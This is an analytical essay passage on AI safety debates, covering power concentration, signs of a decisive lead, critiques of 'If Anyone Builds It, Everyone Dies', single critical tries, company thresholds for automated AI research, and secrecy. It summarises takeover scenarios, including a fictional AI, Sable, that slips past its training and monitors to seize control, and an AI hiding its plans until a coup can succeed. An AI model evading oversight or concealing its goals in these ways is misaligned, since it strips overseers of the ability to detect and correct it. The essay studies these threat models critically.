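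### How to keep power spread out

The Singularity Institute had planned to be the winner itself and to choose good goals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats the concentration of power as a danger to prevent. It proposes spreading data centers and chip production across several democratic countries, so that no single government controls them all. It also proposes that many parties keep access to the best AI, except for dangerous knowledge such as how to make biological weapons, and that developers train their models to refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones.

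The paper considers early agreements especially valuable, because nobody yet knows who will be ahead. A country with a 20 percent chance of controlling everything should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent share. The expected share is the same in both cases, but the first fifth of such enormous wealth is worth far more to its citizens than the rest. Once one country has clearly won, it has no such reason to share. The United States and China could therefore promise now that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

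The promise would be hard to enforce, because a country strong enough to dominate the world is also strong enough to break its agreements. The paper admits that making such commitments credible is very challenging, but suggests that AI could help, for example if each country could verify that the other's automated army was unable to violate the treaty. Spreading data centers across countries would also help, because a country that depends on chips or computing power abroad could lose access to them if it breaks its word.

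The paper also says concentration could be useful. If the United States and its allies had a strong lead, they could slow down during the most dangerous period without losing the race. This resembles MIRI's reason for wanting a large lead. But others would have to trust the leader to use the time as it promised. The paper suggests that they might agree to let the leader stay ahead in return for a share of the benefits, so this proposal also depends on credible commitments.

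### When a lead becomes decisive

A lead is decisive if rivals need longer to catch up than the leader needs to become able to stop them. Suppose the closest rival is four months behind and the leader would need three years to build the factories or weapons that would give it control. The rival has plenty of time. If AI shortens those three years to three months, the same four-month lead is enough. Rankings of models measure only the rival's delay, so they would have to be combined with evidence about the leader's speed and physical power. Several developments would suggest that a lead was becoming decisive:

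- One company stays on top through several generations of models, and its rivals fall further behind in months as well as in test scores. The average delay of open-weight models did rise from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026, but that is too small a change to establish a trend.
- AI speeds up research at one company much more than at its rivals. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic would not widen the company's lead if other companies had sped up equally.
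- The leader moves most of its chips from paying customers to its own research, or one buyer gets most of the supply of new chips.
- A company or country can build its own chips, power stations and robots without suppliers who could refuse to cooperate.
- An army or police force comes to depend on one developer's AI, and nobody outside the chain of command can inspect the AI's instructions or test it for secret loyalties.

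Outsiders could easily miss the first of these signs, because Epoch AI can only rank models that have enough public test results, and companies don't always release their best. Suppose two companies' newest public models are equally good, but one company has released everything it has and the other is using a model that is four months more advanced. The public ranking would show them as tied, despite the four-month gap. The distortion comes from a difference in how long each company waits to release its models. If both waited four months, the ranking would be correct, though out of date. Measuring the real distance between the leading companies would take the kind of access METR had at Anthropic, but at all of them at the same time.

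## Which assumptions persist in AI safety thinking

Hardly anyone in AI safety still expects a small team with ordinary computers to reach superintelligence within weeks. But several habits of thought that fit this expectation persist. People speak of "the AI", as if there will be one system to align. They say humanity gets only one try. They describe a race in which the winner takes everything, and they trust small groups to make decisions in secret. They also ask more readily how the winner should use its power than how to prevent anyone from having so much.

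Concluding that a habit is wrong because of where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the ring because experiments confirm it. An idea's origin does matter if people accepted the idea only because of a premise that has since failed. They then need a new reason to keep it.

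Readers can also easily mistake resemblance for influence. A founder's own account can show that the 2000s picture influenced a company, but citations are weaker evidence. The philosopher David Thorstad lists Good, Solomonoff, Chalmers, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as defenders of the singularity hypothesis. His list shows that they defended similar claims, but not who persuaded whom. Resemblance alone shows even less, because governments ran arms races and kept secrets long before anyone worried about AI.

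### Does "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" need a fast takeoff?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, argue that nobody can build a safe superintelligence with present methods. They say that companies train their models instead of writing them line by line, so they can't choose the goals a model ends up with. Whatever those goals are, more resources and control would help the AI achieve them, and people would be in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that everyone would die and call for an international halt.

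Clara Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, objects that this conclusion needs a fast takeoff, to which Yudkowsky and Soares give two sentences in their introduction. Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, worries about superintelligence herself. She thinks their policy proposals also depend on the old picture. They want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such GPUs would need about 80 years at full speed to do the computation that went into GPT-4, so a limit this low mainly guards against methods far more efficient than today's. (It would also make it harder to hide a large cluster by dividing it among many owners.)

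Collier also points out that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006 from a different premise. At the time, he assumed that people would write an AI's code by hand and expected its values to change drastically as it rewrote itself. Now he argues that an AI will have strange values because nobody writes its code by hand. Both arguments could be sound, but the newer one needs evidence about trained networks, which Collier finds mixed. These networks learn from human writing, and developers have made openly hostile behavior very rare.

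Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He argues that most steps in the book's argument hold however fast AI improves, including the claims that superintelligence is possible, that it would have alien goals and that it would want power. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote their disaster story about an AI, called Sable, that can't improve itself much. Vaniver (2025), a user of the forum LessWrong, notes that Sable considers starting an intelligence explosion but decides against it because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem. MIRI's researchers studied a version of this problem in 2013, asking how an AI could trust its successor.

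In an online reply, Collier conceded that "FOOM" had been the wrong word, but she still thought the story needed a radical break between Sable, the AI in the story, and earlier AI. Sable's engineers let it think for sixteen hours overnight. It finds a way around the training that should have held it back, then carries out a plan that lets it take over the world within months. A commenter answered that earlier models had already had similar thoughts and that the difference is that Sable is capable enough to act on them. The commenter compared the technical advances behind Sable to those that separated GPT-4.5 from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Bensinger (2025) writes in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the overnight run imitates the performance of a later OpenAI model, o3, on a test of visual puzzles.

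The field has made jumps of that size before, so the story doesn't require a takeoff like the one Yudkowsky described in 2008, but the jump must get Sable past all its safeguards before anyone reacts. One commenter who thought MIRI had a good answer to Collier still agreed that, in the story, a new way of thinking makes Sable more capable and defeats its monitors at the same time.

Much of the dispute is about certainty. Collier would agree that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she rejects the stronger claim that no current plan could work. The research leaders quoted in MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

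The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a similar criticism. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1 to 10 percent, depending on the definition, and wants to try everything that might help, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. Bensinger replied that MIRI considers today's safety research insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill then asked how anyone could be so sure of that, when AI may do part of the research and people may find ways to gain more time.

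MacAskill's view also shows that pessimism doesn't depend on takeoff speed alone. He expects a very fast takeoff, and his best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one year. He still thinks people will probably keep control, while Harms thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if AI improves slowly.

The argument that superintelligence would be dangerous doesn't depend on a fast or local takeoff, because an AI that took twenty years to become capable of overpowering people could still have the wrong goals. The argument that it would almost certainly kill everyone also depends on the premise that what people learn from weaker AI won't work on AI capable of overpowering them. A sudden takeoff would support that premise, because it would leave people little time to learn anything. Without one, Yudkowsky and Soares have to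 show that alignment is too hard to solve even with years of practice on increasingly capable AI.

### Speaking of "the AI"

In the 2000s picture, it made sense to speak of a single AI because if one program pulled ahead of all others within weeks, its goals would decide everything. Yudkowsky and Soares still tell their story with a single AI, but they no longer insist on it. They write that they could have described thousands of superhuman AIs around the world waiting for the right day to act. Their online supplement leaves open whether one AI will dominate. Harms also sees no reason why several AIs couldn't take off in parallel.

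Matthew Barnett, who had taken Christiano's side on GPT-3, expects waves of AI to take on more and more responsibility, with developers correcting the flaws of one version in the next. He denies that any one system will be decisive, and compares the process to genetic engineering that makes people a little more capable each generation. Engineered people might eventually hold most of the wealth and high offices, but there would be no first "superhuman" whose birth decided the future.

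One reply was that once people could no longer correct AIs, the well-behaved ones would have to outcompete the rest. Another was that people might pass the point of no return years before any takeover, for example because too much of the economy depended on AI. MIRI similarly argues for acting early because shutting down advanced AI becomes more expensive as more businesses rely on it. These replies show that gradual change can still end badly, but they don't restore the assumption that a single AI takes over, and they bring the argument closer to gradual disempowerment.

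With present technology, it makes sense to speak of "the AI" in a narrower sense, because copies of one model tend to share its flaws. We can therefore ask whether that model has the right goals. This doesn't mean that one model will decide the future, since several companies have models of similar ability.

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected from 233 search results in September 2024. The review found that most of the papers treat AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply keep growing. Almost none discuss the chips, data centers, investment and politics that AI development depends on. Some predict a sudden loss of control, and one suggests that human-level AI could be a "momentary flash" on the way to superintelligence.

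The idea of an AI that needs no suppliers is familiar from the nanotechnology scenarios of the 2000s. But the review can't show how common the idea is in AI safety research generally, because it excluded blogs, books and reports, where much of the debate takes place. Its search terms included "human extinction" and "rogue AI", which probably favored dramatic papers. The review also describes both Hanson and Yudkowsky as believing that advanced AI depends more on an unforeseen idea than on hardware, although Hanson spent much of the 2008 debate arguing against a takeoff driven by a few insights.

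Bareis and colleagues recommend asking whether an author considers economic and material limits, and whether the author has a financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. The first question tests the argument itself, while the second helps readers decide how carefully to check it. Somebody who profits from a claim may still be right, so rejecting the claim for that reason alone would be another case of the genetic fallacy.

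### A single critical try

MIRI still holds Yudkowsky's old view that the first superintelligence must have the right goals from the start. It describes a "first critical try" with little time to learn from weaker systems, and a fast takeoff would leave even less time.

A try is critical if the AI could take over the world should its goals turn out to be wrong. Whether it could depends on the world as well as the AI. The same system might be able to take over a country with poor computer security but not one with good security. Collier makes this point when she denies that there is a particular IQ at which an AI can take over the world. Many takeover stories rely on the AI inventing new organisms, but the biologists she consulted doubted that even a very intelligent AI could do this without many slow experiments.

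Bensinger defends the idea of a critical try with a thought experiment. A ruler gives a general only one new soldier a day, believing that such slow growth makes a coup impossible, but the army eventually becomes large enough for one. The general's loyalty until then is weak evidence of what he will do next, because any earlier coup would have failed. Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers' existing knowledge of spacecraft would help them deflect it, but they might still have only one chance.

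This reasoning doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, so it supports the habit independently. Gradual progress can still improve the odds that a safety method holds. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 10 percent chance of breaking a safety method that worked on the one before, and that AI becomes able to take over after eight generations. If developers jump across all eight at once, the method has a 43 percent chance of still working. If they can test and repair it at every generation, only the risk from the last step remains, and the chance is 90 percent.

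The calculation depends on failures becoming visible before they are dangerous. An AI in the general's position would have a reason to hide its plans, and people would then fix only the problems it let them see. A gradual takeoff may also involve several critical tries instead of one. If five companies each build an AI capable of taking over, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of getting it right, the chance that all five succeed is 59 percent. The odds are better if the AIs that work as intended can contain those that don't.

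In *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler compares aligning AI to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers' tests can only approximate the real conditions. The comparison supports the claim that some problems first appear in the real situation. But NASA could try again after it lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, so the comparison doesn't show that a failure with AI would be final. That depends on whether a misaligned AI could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

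### Thresholds for AI that does AI research

A framework that gives warning before the critical try would be valuable even if people can't learn everything from weaker systems. AI companies' safety frameworks list abilities that should lead to stronger precautions, and several include automated AI research alongside help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. This concern predates measurements of AI doing research. OpenAI warned in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, that an AI able to do AI research by itself could set off an intelligence explosion.

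The companies' 2025 frameworks described the danger in more measurable terms. In OpenAI's April 2025 version, AI reached the "High" level if it helped as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reached "Critical" if it could do research better than human scientists, or if it let OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and kept this up for several months.

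Anthropic's 2025 policy set its highest threshold at two years of average progress in one year. The company measured progress in effective compute, which combines computation with improvements in algorithms. It estimated that effective compute for the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so the threshold was an increase of roughly 1,000-fold in a year. In 2026 Anthropic was still reporting whether AI had doubled the pace of progress.

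These thresholds don't assume a fast takeoff, and some would be useless if one happened. If progress runs at five times its 2024 pace for three months before OpenAI recognizes that it has crossed the threshold, the company will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. That delay might be acceptable in a takeoff that lasts years, but an AI that went from human level to superintelligence in a week would get there before the test produced a result.

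The old picture therefore strongly influenced the decision to watch for automated research, but that decision now has independent support. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which shows that the feedback loop can matter long before AI works without people. Automated research would be worth watching even without acceleration, because if AI does most of the research, it also writes much of the code that trains and tests its successors, and its mistakes or hidden goals could affect them too.

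The evidence doesn't yet show whether the thresholds should be at twice the old pace, five times, or some other speed. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can sustain its own acceleration. A threshold based on that question might give a more useful warning than one based on speed alone, because a company can speed up for a while just by buying more chips.

### A race with one winner

The 2000s picture of a single winner made it seem important that careful people finish first. It influenced some of the companies that now lead the field, including DeepMind, early in its history, and OpenAI. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Transformer's *Book Review* treats this kind of influence as a tragedy, because Yudkowsky's warnings about AI's power also made AI more attractive.

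Altman's remark shows that Yudkowsky influenced the founding of OpenAI, but not which of his beliefs mattered. Altman gave a more specific reason in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, where he doubted that anybody could stop AI development and thought it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. This argument about a race doesn't depend on a program rewriting itself, and could be made about any powerful technology that a rival seemed likely to control.

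OpenAI's 2018 charter is closer to the 2000s picture. The company promised to stop competing and start helping if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first. The promise makes most sense if it is clear when a project is close to AGI, and if the first project to build it matters much more than the others. If capability improves in many small steps, it is harder to tell when the promise should take effect, because every new model brings several companies closer at once.

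Anthropic relied more on observed trends. In a 2023 account of its views on safety, it expected very powerful AI largely because of scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more data and computing power. It argued that safety researchers needed access to the most capable models, which it would have to build itself. This resembles the Singularity Institute's plan for careful people to build a dangerous technology. But the argument for access also holds if progress is gradual and no company ever gains a decisive lead.

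MIRI itself now rejects the idea that the "right" people have to build superintelligence before the wrong ones do. It argues that no developer could control a superintelligence with present methods, so the first to build one would die along with everyone else. If this is right, companies may have nothing to gain from winning the race. But this conclusion depends on MIRI's pessimism about alignment, and people who expect AI to be obedient will still see a large benefit in building it first.

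The claim that whoever builds advanced AI first takes everything is supported only under some conditions, because the value of a lead depends on how fast AI improves and who has the chips. A company that treats the claim as certain, and so believes second place is worthless, has less reason to delay a dangerous model, even if rivals would have time to catch up.

### Trusted groups and secrecy

OpenAI's early emails contain unusually direct evidence that the expectation of a sudden, or "hard", takeoff encouraged secrecy. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, discussed an essay by Scott Alexander about whether developers should publish their work. Sutskever summarized its main worry as being that, if a hard takeoff is possible and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI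 first. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in its name to mean sharing the benefits, and thought it was fine not to share the science.

In 2024 Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Its founding statement promised a small, exceptional team and only one product, a safe superintelligence. This resembles the Singularity Institute's plan more closely than anything the larger companies had proposed, although the new company expected to need large amounts of computing power. Sutskever's 2016 email shows that he knew the argument about hard takeoff, but he may have arrived at the plan independently. In a 2025 interview he said he now attached more importance to releasing AI gradually and in advance, so that people could see what it can do.

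Some secrecy is justified whether or not takeoff is fast. Someone who steals a model may be able to remove its safeguards. A description of how to speed up AI research can help careless developers as much as careful ones, which was McCandlish's reason for redacting METR's assessment. But secrecy can delay rivals only until they discover the same method independently. In the 2000s picture, a delay of four months could have been enough for a project to finish, but it would cover only a small part of a takeoff that lasts several years.

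Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, which was part of Dai's objection to MIRI's original plan. A company can reduce this risk by showing sensitive material to outside experts who agree not to publish it. Anthropic did something like this with METR, so a company can protect dangerous information without leaving every judgment to the people who built the AI.

The case for letting a small group decide for everyone is weaker than it was. The original reason was that a takeoff lasting weeks would leave no time to consult governments, let alone the public. If takeoff lasts years, that reason no longer applies. Governments may still act too slowly or choose badly, but this would have to be shown for the particular decision, not inferred from the speed of self-improvement. Showing it also wouldn't establish that a company would choose better.

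### Treating concentrated power as a given

People who thought a single winner was unavoidable asked how the winner should use its power, since they had little reason to ask how to prevent one. Yudkowsky proposed one answer, that an AI should follow humanity's considered wishes. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a related approach in which a coalition of democracies would secure a lead in AI, use it to gain military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for cooperation.

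Amodei's proposal resembles a singleton with several members, but part of his case for it is based on rivalry between democracies and dictatorships, which doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. The proposal still requires the coalition's governments to remain democratic while they control an unusually powerful military, and to share the benefits once they no longer need anyone's cooperation.

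Even in OpenAI's early years, some people treated concentrated power as a danger. In a 2017 email to Musk, Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that one of OpenAI's goals was to avoid a dictatorship based on AGI, and they objected to a proposed arrangement because it could have given Musk that kind of control. OpenAI's charter also promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". So not everyone who expected AGI to bring enormous power took it for granted that one person should hold it.

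Academic writing on existential risk has paid little attention to the companies that already hold such power. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 papers and identified one that explicitly discusses the strategic interests and power of large technology companies. Their sample ends before the newer work on AI-enabled coups. Concentration of power is one of the main subjects of that work, which doesn't depend on the old assumption that one project will leave all others behind.

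MIRI's current plan doesn't depend on a trustworthy winner, but it would still give somebody a lot of power. MIRI wants governments to track advanced chips, confine frontier AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and create an "off switch" with a clear chain of command. Harms argues that ordinary people would hardly notice the limit on chips, since eight top GPUs cost more than $200,000. But whoever controls the sites could decide which companies or countries may use them. MacAskill worries that people who accept the book's argument might support extreme centralization of AI development, which would make it easier for people to seize power. An authority that can only stop projects has far less power than one with a superintelligence, but it could use the monitored sites to build one.
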